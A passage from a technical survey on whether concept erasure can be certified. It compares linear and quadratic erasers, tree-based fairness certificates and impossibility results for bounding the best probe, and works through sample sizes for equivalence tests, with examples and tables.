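of the variance in a balanced concept. For an eraser fitted on 100,000 biographies, this is about 0.8%. Such a bound covers every choice of weights, whereas a confidence interval for a trained probe covers only one. It still does not bound accuracy, since a linear cut-off can sometimes beat chance even when the averages agree exactly.

### Extensions beyond linear probes

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomials. If the classes have the same averages, variances and covariances, no quadratic predictor beats the best constant predictor under a convex loss. Matching higher moments, such as the averages of products of three coordinates, gives the same guarantee for higher-degree polynomials.

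Their eraser, QLEACE, guards against quadratic predictors by applying a different transformation to each class so that the classes' averages and covariances match. This can add new information about the class, because each transformation affects the higher moments differently. When Quirke and Belrose trained two modern image classifiers, which are more flexible than quadratic predictors, on a dataset erased this way, learning was slow at first. After about 16 passes through the data, the error dropped sharply, and the classifiers eventually did better than on the original images. A variant that applies the same transformation to every image avoids adding class information, but leaves some of the quadratic information in place.

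Saillenfest and Lemberger try to match the whole distributions of the classes. They map the vectors into a much richer set of features, defined by a kernel, and minimise the distance between the class averages. With a suitable kernel, equal averages would imply identical distributions. But the optimisation only brings the averages closer to equality, so they still need probes to find out how much information is left.

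### Bounding every classifier by counting

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) comes from research on fair decisions, in which an organisation wants to share data about people without enabling others to discriminate. It trains a decision tree, which sorts people into cells through a series of tests on their features. Everyone in a cell receives the same representation, so the representation gives a later classifier no information about a person beyond their cell.

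The best possible probe for gender is then easy to describe. It answers "female" in every cell that contains a larger share of all women than of all men. Its accuracy on balanced classes is

Σᵢ p(i) · max( f(i) / 2f, m(i) / 2m ),

where p(i) is the share of people in cell i, f(i) and m(i) are the shares of women and men within that cell, and f and m are their shares overall. Researchers can estimate all of these by counting.

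Jovanović and colleagues turn the counts into an upper bound that holds with 95% confidence:

1. They fit the tree on a training sample.
2. They use the same sample to bound the overall shares of women and men, with a 0.5% chance of error. Reusing it is safe because these shares do not depend on the tree.
3. In a second sample, they count the women and men in each cell and compute Clopper–Pearson bounds on their shares. They divide a 4% chance of error among the cells, so that all the bounds hold at once. This gives an upper bound tᵢ on the max term for each cell.
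4. In a third sample of n people, they average the tᵢ and add (largest tᵢ − smallest tᵢ) · √(ln 200 / 2n), to allow for error in the estimated cell sizes. This step has another 0.5% chance of error.
5. The result, S, is an upper bound on the best possible accuracy, so S − ½ bounds the best possible advantage.

They report 2S − 1, which bounds the *demographic parity distance*, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions. The largest difference any classifier can produce equals the total variation distance, which is twice the best advantage.

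#### An example with four cells

Suppose a tree sorts biographies into four cells. Half of the 100,000 training biographies are about women, and the second sample has 10,000 biographies in each cell.

| Cell | Women | Men | Larger share | Upper bound | tᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 5,200 | 4,800 | 52% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 3 | 4,900 | 5,100 | 51% | 52.3% | 52.8% |
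| 4 | 4,900 | 5,100 | 51% | 52.3% | 52.8% |

The last column is slightly higher than the one before it because the overall shares of women and men are also uncertain. If the third sample contains 20,000 biographies spread evenly over the cells, the average is 52.76% and step 4 adds 0.02 points, so the best possible probe is right at most 52.8% of the time. The counts alone would give an accuracy of 51%.

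The representation passes an equivalence test with a margin of three percentage points, and here the conclusion applies to every probe. But this result depends on having few cells. If the same 40,000 biographies were spread over 400 cells, each with exactly 50 women and 50 men, the counts would show no gender information, yet the upper bound on probe accuracy would be about 70%.

#### Certified and measured differences

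Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on US census data, where the task was to predict income and the concept was sex, and on health records, where the task was to predict a measure of illness and the concept was being over 60. The first six rows of the table come from an experiment that varied the tree's priorities and its maximum number of cells. The last row is for a representation of the health records.

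| Tree | Most cells allowed | Task accuracy | Measured difference | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Favours fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Balanced | 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Favours accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Favours accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |
| Health records | not stated | 79.3% | 0.262 | 0.391 |

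Halving each certified bound gives a bound on the advantage. With a margin of two percentage points, the fairness-focused tree passes when limited to three or five cells, but narrowly fails with eight. Its task accuracy with at most five cells is 76.0%.

Statistical caution explains only part of the gap between the last two columns. The measured differences come from classifiers trained to do the task, while the bound also covers classifiers trained to discriminate. For the health records, Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below 0.391. Some certificates are too loose to be of much use. For one group of diagnoses, the measured difference was at most 0.05 but the certified bound was 0.57, which would allow a probe to be right 78.5% of the time.

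As with an equivalence test, researchers have to choose the tree before they look at the second and third samples.

### Guarantees with a threshold set by the user

FARE's users learn the bound only after training the tree. FRG, introduced in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), lets users choose the threshold and the confidence level in advance. It trains an encoder on one part of the data and tests it on another. If the upper bound on unfairness is below the threshold, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and does not try a second encoder.

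The 2023 version makes no assumption about the adversary, the classifier that tries to recover the concept. It bounds the mutual information between representation and concept, which limits every classifier. But the bound is very strict. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.2 on a census dataset required mutual information below 0.0044, and the resulting encoder kept the actual difference near zero but lost considerable accuracy. For their main comparisons, Luo, Hoag and Thomas aimed for a smaller difference of 0.08 but allowed an estimated mutual information of up to 0.32. They acknowledge that this gives up the formal guarantee.

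*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that replaces mutual information with an adversary trained to predict the concept from the representation. A confidence interval on separate data bounds the difference the adversary achieves. In experiments on three datasets, the encoders stayed within the threshold in at least 90% of runs, as intended.

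The proof for this version assumes the best possible adversary, which Luo and colleagues approximate with an ordinary trained model. In practice, the certificate is an equivalence test on one trained probe. If an encoder left the two groups in small, interspersed clusters, a neural network might miss them and the encoder would pass. The experiments do not rule this out, because they also measured unfairness with trained classifiers. Luo and colleagues fairly criticise FARE's certificates for often being several times larger than the threshold a user wants, but FARE's bounds hold against every classifier without assuming that anyone has found the best one.

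### Objections and replies

Although FARE sorts people into at most a few dozen cells, Jovanović and colleagues' most accurate trees came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy achieved with the unedited features on the census and health data, which are tables of personal characteristics. Fairer trees lose more accuracy. In the table above, the fairness-focused tree with at most three cells reaches 73.5%, compared with 81.2% for the most accurate tree. The choice of cells also matters, because both the measured and the certified differences were much larger when Jovanović and colleagues replaced the tree with a standard clustering method that groups people by general similarity.

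Language models are a harder case because a model would probably be useless if each of its internal vectors had to be one of fifty. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also assumes a finite set of representations, on the grounds that English has finitely many words, but counting the examples in each cell is practical only if each cell contains many.

LEACE does little enough damage to be used inside a working model. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove linear information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, still much better than the 2.90 from guessing by word frequencies alone.

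Critics of LEACE object that a linear guarantee is too weak, and the neural networks' scores on the celebrity photographs support this objection. Defenders can reply that the guarantee's limits are explicit and that it is useful when the later classifier is linear. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. Unrestricted representations are hard to certify for a related reason, since they have no small set of cells to count.

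Both kinds of guarantee also depend on the population sampled. If a company applies a FARE tree to people from another country, the shares of women and men in each cell may differ, and the certificate no longer applies. Jovanović and colleagues found some deterioration when they trained on Californian census data from 2015 and tested on data from 2016. The certificate is easy to recompute if labelled data are available, because the tree stays fixed and researchers only have to recount the women and men in each cell.

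#### Leakage within subgroups

A guarantee for the whole population may not hold within subgroups. Belrose and colleagues trained a classifier to predict professions from BERT's vectors and compared how often it correctly predicted each profession for men and for women. LEACE reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors.

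He and colleagues prove that this kind of leakage is unavoidable when the concept is associated with the task and the vectors still carry linear information about the task. In their example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the concept is whether the patient has a chest tube. About 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. A useful linear score for collapsed lungs would therefore be higher on average for images with a tube. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so the score must depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

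After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes in new images, with an average AUC of 0.771 within the diagnosis groups. Sampling error does not explain all of this, because a linear attacker still reached 0.564 in one group and 0.530 in the other when He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the same images they released. Their own variant equalises the averages within each diagnosis and reduced these figures to 0.502 and 0.483. It deliberately leaves the overall association between tubes and collapsed lungs in place.

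Even full independence does not prevent this problem. Suppose half of all patients have a collapsed lung, half have a tube, the two are independent, and the representation records only whether a patient has exactly one of them. By itself, the representation contains no information about tubes, and a FARE certificate based on a large sample would be close to zero. But anyone who has both the representation and the diagnosis can work out whether the patient has a tube. To rule this out, researchers would have to compute a separate certificate for each diagnosis, as Jovanović and colleagues do when they adapt FARE to other definitions of fairness.

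## Whether a finite sample can bound the best possible probe

FARE can bound every probe because it sorts people into a few cells that researchers can count. An ordinary erased vector has no such cells, so researchers would have to estimate a bound on the best possible probe from a sample. For some quantities, however, a sample can give only an upper bound or only a lower bound.

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, uses the number of peaks in a density curve as an example. A sample can justify saying, with 95% confidence, that the curve has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because there may be others too narrow to show up in the data. To bound such a quantity from below, Donoho collects all the distributions that fit the sample well enough to remain plausible and takes the quantity's smallest value among them. If the collection includes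 the true distribution 95% of the time, this value is a valid lower bound with 95% confidence. Roughly, the method works for quantities that a slight change in the distribution can raise sharply but not lower sharply.

The total variation distance (TV) between women's and men's representations can change greatly when the representations barely move. Suppose that on some coordinate both genders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that TV is 0. If we divide the range into a million equal slices, then move every woman to the nearest odd-numbered slice and every man to the nearest even-numbered one, nobody has to move by more than a millionth, but TV rises to 1. The plausible distributions therefore always include one with a TV of 1, so the largest TV among them is useless as an upper bound.

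Let A* be the best advantage any probe can achieve. No probe's advantage exceeds A*, so researchers can get a lower bound on A* by training one probe and scoring it on fresh data. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) turns classifier scores into such lower bounds at a chosen confidence level. A claim of absence needs an upper bound on A*, which has to hold for every probe at once, including those that nobody has trained.

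*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) gives the size of the gap. If a probe has error R on balanced classes and the best possible probe has error R*, then

TV = (1 − 2R) + 2 · (R − R*).

A test set provides a good estimate of R, which limits R* only from above.

The direction of the bound is easy to get wrong. In *FADE*, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) remove concepts from text-to-image models by training a discriminator to tell images made from prompts that mention the concept from images made from matching prompts that do not, and training the image model to fool it. They argue that if the discriminator cannot exceed 55% accuracy, the total variation distance between the two sets of images is at most 0.1.

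This would be correct for the best possible discriminator, whose accuracy is ½ + TV/2. For a trained discriminator, a true accuracy of 55% means that TV is at least 0.1. The second term in the formula above could add up to 0.9, so TV could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an ideal discriminator and rely on a sufficiently expressive one to come close. But theirs is a poor candidate, because they trained the image model to defeat it.

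### Two populations that look alike

Even if a trained probe is close to the best one, no method can confirm this from a finite sample for every distribution, as a simple example shows.

Suppose an erased representation takes N different values, all equally likely. In an *independent* population, each person's gender is a coin flip, whatever their value. In a *lookup* population, one coin flip per value sets the gender of everyone with that value. A probe that stores each value's gender is always right in the lookup population.

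Researchers draw n biographies. If no value occurs twice, the labels are n separate coin flips in either population, so the sample cannot help to tell the two apart. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of biographies, and each pair shares a value with probability 1/N. The probability of any repeat is therefore at most

n²/(2N).

With n = 5,000 and N = 250 million, this is 5%.

If a method wrongly claims near-absence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, then it makes that claim at most 5% of the time in the lookup population, where the claim is false. Samples from the independent population look the same except in 5% of cases, so the method can claim near-absence there at most 10% of the time. Its power is therefore at most 10%, even though gender really is gone from that population. Ignoring the data and declaring one eraser in twenty successful at random would also respect the 5% limit,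 and would have 5% power.

A larger sample helps only if the table's size is fixed. With a table of 250 million values, about five pairs among 50,000 biographies would share a value. In the lookup population, all five pairs would match in gender, which would happen only one time in 32 if gender were independent of the value. But a table of 25 billion values would be as hard to detect with 50,000 biographies as one of 250 million is with 5,000, and a vector of 768 numbers can take enough distinct values for far larger tables.

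The argument also works for continuous inputs, which never repeat exactly. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) spreads each value of a similar construction over its own small interval. The position within an interval is unrelated to the label, so it doesn't help a classifier. For any learning method and any sample size n, the paper uses 2n such intervals to build a distribution on which a perfect classifier exists, but the method has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more.

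Estimating the lowest error is no easier than finding a confidence bound for it. The lowest error is ½ in the independent population and 0 in the lookup population. An estimate computed from the sample will usually be the same in both, so it must be off by about a quarter on average across the two. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, prove that no estimate of the lowest error has a guaranteed rate of convergence unless the distribution meets further conditions. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, reach the same conclusion for squared error. Some classifiers approach the best possible accuracy for every distribution as the sample grows, but nobody can say in advance how much data they will need.

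Measuring TV directly does not avoid the problem. The obvious estimate compares the two samples directly, but in continuous data no woman has exactly the same vector as any man, so the estimate is always 1. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) explains that no estimator of TV works for all distributions, and recommends distances that measure only smoother differences. One is the kernel distance, which for balanced classes is the square root of eight times HSIC. Researchers can estimate it reliably, but it too bounds TV only from below. In the earlier example of two bell curves with standard deviations 1 and 3, the kernel distance is about 0.45. With a Gaussian kernel, TV is at least half of this, or 0.23, while its true value is 0.48. A low HSIC after erasure therefore puts no upper limit on what a probe could achieve.

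### How many labels a probe class can fit

The lookup table is a probe with unlimited memory, but many claims of absence concern a narrower class, such as linear probes or networks of a certain size. For these, whether a finite sample can bound the best probe depends on how well the class can fit arbitrary labels.

Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, study methods that use n examples to compute a lower bound on the lowest error in a class. The bound must be correct with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution. They prove that, for any N of at least n,

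P(bound > lowest error the class achieves on N examples) ≤ α + n²/(2N).

The proof generalises the lookup argument by treating a list of N examples as a whole population. If researchers draw n examples from the list with replacement, a valid method must give a bound no higher than the lowest error any probe achieves on the list, except with probability α. Drawing without replacement changes the sample only if an example would have repeated, which happens with probability at most n²/(2N). If the list itself is random, n examples drawn from it without replacement are an ordinary sample of n.

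Müller and colleagues mainly ask whether data can show that every model in a class makes some errors. They find three regimes:

- If the class cannot fit n examples perfectly, a lower bound above zero is always available.
- If it can perfectly fit many more than n² examples, every valid bound is trivial, meaning that it is above zero hardly more often than a random guess would be.
- Between these extremes, the answer depends on the class.

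A claim of absence needs a much stronger conclusion, that every probe's error is close to one half. The same theorem applies, but with a margin of two percentage points, a class can prevent this conclusion by fitting only 52% of the labels instead of all of them. Let N now be the number of random labels that a class can fit with 52% accuracy. If n is below about √(N/10), no valid method can show near-absence more than 10% of the time. If n is well above N, the probes' scores on their own training data can provide a bound. The table gives rough values.

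| Probe class | Random labels it can fit with 52% accuracy | Too few examples for any valid method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 768 coordinates | at least 250,000 | 150 |
| Linear, 100,000 coordinates | at least 32 million | 1,800 |
| Network that can memorise 10 million examples | about 250 million | 5,000 |

These figures for linear probes assume uncorrelated, normally distributed coordinates. A probe that classifies by the difference between the class averages then gets about ½ + 0.4 · √(d/N) of random labels right on its training data, where d is the number of coordinates. Correlated coordinates would lower the figures. A network that memorises 10 million labels out of 250 million and guesses the other 240 million gets 52% right.

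#### The in-between cases

Most erasure studies fall between the extremes. A network with 128 hidden units has about 100,000 weights, so it can memorise very roughly that many examples. By the same reasoning as in the table, 500 biographies could not show that all such networks fail, but the theorem does not settle whether 50,000 could.

For linear probes with many more coordinates than examples, Müller and colleagues close most of the gap. If the vectors are normally distributed, the chance that a valid method can rule out a perfect linear fit is at most

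α + ½ · √(n/(d − n − 1)),

even when the outcome is pure noise. Suppose researchers join the vectors from many layers into one of 100,000 coordinates and have 5,000 labelled examples. The limit is then about 16%. The theorem concerns continuous outcomes, but it carries over to yes-or-no labels, because replacing each outcome with its sign can only remove information. If researchers cannot even rule out a perfect linear probe, they cannot show that all linear probes are near chance.

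The more encouraging example does not apply to binary concepts. It shows that a useful bound can exist for functions with at most m different output values, even when m is of the order of n², but it requires outcomes that are all different, as in regression. With a binary concept, functions with two output values already include every possible probe, and the lookup population rules out any useful bound.

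#### Bounds from the training score

When the sample is large enough, the bound comes from a score that researchers usually ignore. The best probe in a class is a fixed function, so its error on a sample is close to its true error. The probe that fits the sample best must do at least as well on that sample. Its training error is therefore, apart from sampling fluctuation, no higher than the lowest true error in the class. Müller and colleagues give a precise version, in which R̂ is the lowest training error that any probe in the class can reach:

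lowest true error ≥ R̂ − √(2 · R̂ · ln(1/α) / n).

With a million examples, R̂ near one half and α = 0.05, the correction is 0.2 percentage points. Overfitting is a larger obstacle, because the best-fitting linear probe scores above chance on its training data even when there is no gender information. Bringing this excess below δ takes on the order of d/δ² examples, where d is the number of coordinates, or about two million for 768 coordinates and a margin of 0.02. This requirement holds for every distribution. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the gap between a trained classifier and the best in a limited class shrinks with sample size at a rate that holds for every distribution, but the gap between that class and the best classifier of any kind can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the class grows.

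The formula also requires the lowest training error that any probe in the class can achieve, which may be lower than the error a training run finds. When probes are scored by accuracy, finding this minimum can be infeasible even for linear probes. For networks large enough to memorise the sample, the minimum is usually zero, which makes the bound useless. Akbari and colleagues trained a five-layer network that failed to fit even its training data, but this did not establish a bound, because other weights in the same network might have fitted the data well. If the optimiser got stuck, the concept would look absent even if it were present.

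### Estimating the best linear fit with few examples

Researchers need far fewer examples if they make assumptions. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2019) shows that one can estimate how well the best linear function would predict a label, even when there are too few examples to find that function.

Their simplest method assumes that the coordinates have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation, or that researchers know the covariances and can rescale the vectors accordingly. It also limits how heavy the tails of the distribution can be. With balanced classes, code gender as c = 1 for women and −1 for men, and compute the average of

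cᵢ · cⱼ · (xᵢ · xⱼ)

over all pairs of examples, where xᵢ · xⱼ is the inner product of their vectors. This estimates the share of the variance in gender that the best linear function explains. Its expected value is the squared distance between the women's and men's average vectors, divided by four.

The method needs fewer examples because it estimates only the distance between the averages, which is a single number, and not the direction in which they differ, which takes 768 numbers to specify. The errors in the separate coordinates partly cancel when added up. If there is no gender information, the estimate has a standard error of about √(2d)/n, so the number of examples needed grows with √d instead of d.

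With 1,000 examples and 768 coordinates, the standard error is about 0.04, so an estimate of zero would rule out a linear probe that explains more than roughly 7% of the variance in the labels. With 10,000 examples, the limit falls to about 0.7%. If both classes were normally distributed with equal covariances, these limits would correspond to best linear accuracies of about 61% and 53%. An ordinary least-squares fit to the same 1,000 examples would appear to explain about 77% of the variance even if the labels were random.

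This is consistent with the impossibility result for linear probes with more coordinates than examples, because that result applies to methods that must be valid for every distribution. Kong and Valiant prove a similar result. Without assumptions about the covariances or the size of the weights, no method can reliably distinguish a perfect linear relationship from pure noise until the number of examples is proportional to d, because the whole signal may lie in directions in which the vectors hardly vary. If researchers do not know the covariances but can bound the weights and variances, the requirement lies in between, growing as d to the power 1 − √ε for an error of order ε, or d to the power 0.9 when ε = 0.01.

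Erasure researchers are in a good position to meet the covariance assumption. Estimating the covariances takes at least as many vectors as coordinates, but the vectors need no labels, so researchers can produce them by running the model on more text. Directions with very small variance would still need care, because rescaling the vectors magnifies any error in estimating these directions.

Estimating the best possible accuracy requires much stronger assumptions than estimating explained variance. Kong and Valiant estimate the error of the best linear classifier only for normally distributed vectors with equally common classes, and they assume that the probability of each label follows a logistic curve along one direction. They also cite a result showing that, for labels without such structure, distinguishing a best linear accuracy of 99% from one of 51% is computationally intractable in the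 worst case.

An erased representation could easily violate the logistic assumption. In the example of two bell curves with equal means, the explained variance is zero, so the logistic model would wrongly imply that no one-sided cut-off beats 50%.

The method also extends to nonlinear functions if researchers compute nonlinear features and then look for the best linear function of those. All products of two coordinates, including squares, would add about 295,000 features to the original 768. If these features met the conditions, 10,000 labelled examples would give a standard error of about 0.08, but rescaling the features would take at least 296,000 unlabelled vectors. The result would cover quadratic probes under squared error but not the lookup table.

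### Limits on measuring mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that might seem to settle the question of absence. Suppose a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from n examples, with 99% confidence for every distribution. If n is at least 50, then with probability at least 96% the bound is no larger than

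2 · ln n + 5,

in natural units.

The theorem limits how much mutual information one can prove from a finite sample. For 5,000 examples the limit is about 22 nats, but a binary concept can share at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, with any representation. The theorem therefore has no practical effect on a probe study of binary gender labels, and it does not by itself rule out showing that mutual information is small.

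The two populations above rule this out for methods that must work for every distribution. The mutual information between representation and gender is zero in the independent population and 0.69 in the lookup population, yet 5,000 examples will usually look the same in both. McAllester and Stratos use a similar argument about repeated values, but for the opposite purpose. They replace a distribution over very many values with one over a limited number and show that a sample would rarely reveal the change, so a method cannot safely report more information than the limited distribution could contain.

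### Smoothness and plausibility

A natural reply to these impossibility results is that real representations do not resemble random lookup tables. If nearby vectors have similar probabilities of belonging to a woman, a sample contains information about vectors outside it, and researchers can use it to estimate the lowest error any probe could achieve.

The difficulty is the number of dimensions. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) gives an estimator of the lowest error whose mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as

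N^(−2γ/(γ + d)),

where N is the number of examples and γ measures how smooth the two densities are. With γ = 1 and five coordinates, halving the mean squared error takes eight times as many examples. With 768 coordinates, this guarantee would require about 10¹¹⁶ times as many. The vectors may really vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, but even with 20 the factor is about 1,400.

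Tests of independence face the same obstacle. *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests* (2020) proves that no sample size makes a valid test certain to detect every dependence of a given strength. *BET on Independence* (2016) proves this for dependence measured by total variation distance, and proposes testing at a sequence of resolutions. At each resolution, a large enough sample can reveal every dependence of a given size, leaving only finer patterns hidden. Researchers could use this to say that gender is absent down to a stated level of detail. But even the coarsest resolution is infeasible for full vectors, because splitting each of 768 coordinates in half produces more than 10²³¹ cells.

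We have no reason to expect ordinary training to store gender in a random table, so if many varied and well-trained probes fail, it is reasonable to suspect that little gender information is left.

This reasoning is weaker for erasers trained against probes, because this training tends to leave behind information that those probes miss. The networks that missed what a support vector machine could read, and the quadratic eraser that added class information, show that probes can miss information even without a random lookup table. A probe's failure is therefore better evidence if the probe differs in kind from those used to train the eraser, and if researchers have shown that it can find small, interspersed clusters that they planted in the data.

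## How many examples an absence claim needs

Sample size alone can determine whether a concept looks erased. The table gives the full results for the two dialect datasets that Simai and colleagues tested with HSIC. Each figure is the number of subsamples, out of 20, in which the test rejected independence.

| Dataset | Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-MENTION | Original | 20 | 20 | 20 |
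| DIAL-MENTION | Erased | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | Original | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | Erased | 0 | 4 | 10 |

In the first column of results, the test found dialect in every subsample of the original vectors and in none of the 20 subsamples of the erased ones. The second result mainly shows that the test has little power at this sample size, so this column alone is not good evidence that dialect is gone. If the test detected the remaining dialect information more than 14% of the time, it would probably have done so at least once in 20 attempts.

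With 2,000 tweets, the conclusion depends on how many subsamples the reader sees. A researcher with one subsample would have a four in five chance of finding no dialect information. All 20 together suggest that some remains, because four or more false alarms would occur less than 2% of the time if dialect were gone. With 5,000 tweets, most readers of the full row would conclude that some dialect information survived, but a researcher with one subsample would still miss it about a third of the time on DIAL-MENTION and half the time on DIAL-SENTIMENT.

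The original vectors are a weak control. The HSIC values expected by chance shrink in inverse proportion to the sample size. Since erasure reduced HSIC 84-fold on DIAL-MENTION, detecting the remaining dialect information in 84,000 erased tweets is very roughly as easy as detecting dialect in 1,000 original ones.

Simai and colleagues also trained three kinds of probe on the erased vectors. The table shows how accurately each predicted the concept.

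| Probe | Gender in biographies | DIAL-MENTION | DIAL-SENTIMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

They conclude that their main results do not depend on the type of probe. That seems too strong for DIAL-MENTION, where the network beat the majority share by 2.8 points and the nearest-neighbour probe beat it by 7.2. On DIAL-SENTIMENT, every probe scored within about a point of the majority share, yet the HSIC test detected dialect in half of the larger subsamples. The labels there are unbalanced, so comparing accuracies can miss leftover information.

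A probe with a true accuracy of 57.3% on balanced labels needs only about 290 test tweets to beat chance significantly in 80% of samples, but that count excludes the tweets used to train it. Researchers therefore need to plan both the number of test tweets, which determines how precisely they can measure a probe's accuracy, and the number of training tweets, which determines how good the probe is.

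### Detecting a small advantage

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, calculate how often a trained classifier will reveal a difference between two groups. For a probe with true advantage A and n balanced test examples, the power is about

Φ( (A · √n − z/2) / √(¼ − A²) ),

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the probe has no advantage, its score has a standard error of 1/(2√n), so a score is significant when it exceeds one half by z/(2√n). The formula gives the probability that a probe with advantage A scores above that threshold.

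Suppose the probe is right 51% of the time, so A = 0.01. The test's power is about 16% with 1,000 test examples and 41% with 5,000, and it reaches 80% at about 15,500. With 1,000 examples, researchers should therefore expect a non-significant result whether the advantage is zero or one percentage point.

### Showing that the advantage is below a margin

For an equivalence test, researchers need enough examples to reach the conclusion "near-absent" when it is true. In the one-sided version, they can claim near-absence if the observed accuracy plus 1.645 standard errors is at most ½ + δ. If the true advantage is zero, the observed accuracy will be no more than 0.842 standard errors above one half in 80% of samples. The test therefore has 80% power when

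(1.645 + 0.842) · 1/(2√n) ≤ δ, or n ≥ 1.55/δ².

The two-sided version needs more examples because the score can also fall too far below one half. To pass both tests 80% of the time, the probe can fail each only 10% of the time, so 1.282 replaces 0.842 and the requirement becomes n ≥ 2.14/δ².

| Margin δ | One-sided, no true advantage | Two-sided, no true advantage | True advantage of δ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
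| 0.05 | 619 | 857 | 2,474 |
| 0.02 | 3,865 | 5,353 | 15,457 |
| 0.01 | 15,457 | 21,410 | 61,826 |
| 0.005 | 61,826 | 85,639 | 247,303 |

Halving the margin δ quadruples the number of examples needed. The one-sided test also needs four times as many examples if the true advantage is δ/2 rather than zero, because the data must then distinguish δ/2 from δ. The two-sided test needs the same number as the one-sided test in that case, since the score is very unlikely to reach the lower limit. As Singh notes for comparisons of language models, the number needed grows without bound as the true difference approaches the margin. If an eraser leaves an advantage of 0.009, passing the test at a margin of 0.01 would take about 1.5 million test examples.

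Planning for a true advantage of exactly zero is optimistic, especially with erasers that only approximate independence. It is safer to plan for the advantage researchers expect the eraser to leave.

Singh's planning formula uses a z-value of 0.842 for power in a two-sided test. This gives about 60% power when the true difference is zero, not the 80% Singh states. On 17.66% of the items in one example, only one of two compressed versions of a model answered correctly. For a margin of two points, the formula gives 2,730 items, but 80% power would require about 3,780.

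A one-sided test for absence within a margin δ needs as many examples as a test to detect an advantage of δ, because both must distinguish an accuracy of ½ from ½ + δ. However, a non-significant result from a sample of that size does not show absence. With 15,457 test examples, a probe's accuracy is significantly above chance if it exceeds about 50.66%, but it supports absence within one percentage point only if it is at most about 50.34%, so an accuracy of 50.5% supports neither conclusion.

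Avitan and colleagues had 2,400 examples per setting, but would have needed about 62,000 to pass even the one-sided test at their half-point threshold. With 2,400 examples, a probe whose answers were unrelated to roughly balanced labels would score within half a point of chance only about 38% of the time. With their strongest eraser, probes scored that close in 34 of 38 settings. This high rate probably has other causes, such as their choice of the erasure step closest to chance, or probes that give every input the same answer.

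#### Rare concepts and related examples

The table assumes balanced, unrelated examples. If a share p of the test examples has the concept and researchers weight the two classes equally, they need 1/(4p(1 − p)) times as many examples. This factor is only 1.07 for DIAL-SENTIMENT, but 5.3 for a concept that holds in 5% of cases. For that rarer concept, a margin of two points takes about 20,300 examples, of which roughly 1,000 have the concept.

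Related examples also increase the number needed. In the earlier example with 50 tweets per author, they multiply the requirement by 5.9, so a margin of two points needs about 22,800 tweets from 456 authors. Adding authors would help much more than adding tweets from the same few authors.

Pairing, which means scoring two probes on the same examples, can reduce the number of examples needed when the claim is relative, such as that a new eraser leaves no more information than an old one. If researchers score probes for both erasers on the same biographies, the precision of the comparison depends on how often only one of the two probes is right. Singh found that pairing cut the number of items needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark. By Singh's formula, a typical comparison on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, needed 2,164 items with pairing and 7,727 without. The reduction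 would be smaller for probes near chance, which can disagree often because both are guessing.

### The training budget

A large test set measures a badly trained probe very precisely. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, use a formula that shows how much a linear probe can lose for lack of training data. It assumes that both classes follow normal distributions with the same known covariance. If the class averages are Δ standard deviations apart in d dimensions, and the probe learns from N examples, half from each class, its expected accuracy is about

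Φ( (Δ/2) / √(1 + 4d/(N · Δ²)) ).

With unlimited training data, the second term under the root vanishes and the accuracy reaches its maximum, Φ(Δ/2). Suppose this maximum is 55% and the representation has 768 coordinates. The last column of the table gives the number of test examples needed to detect the trained probe's advantage with 80% power.

| Training examples | Probe's true accuracy | Test examples needed |
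|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.7% | 30,500 |
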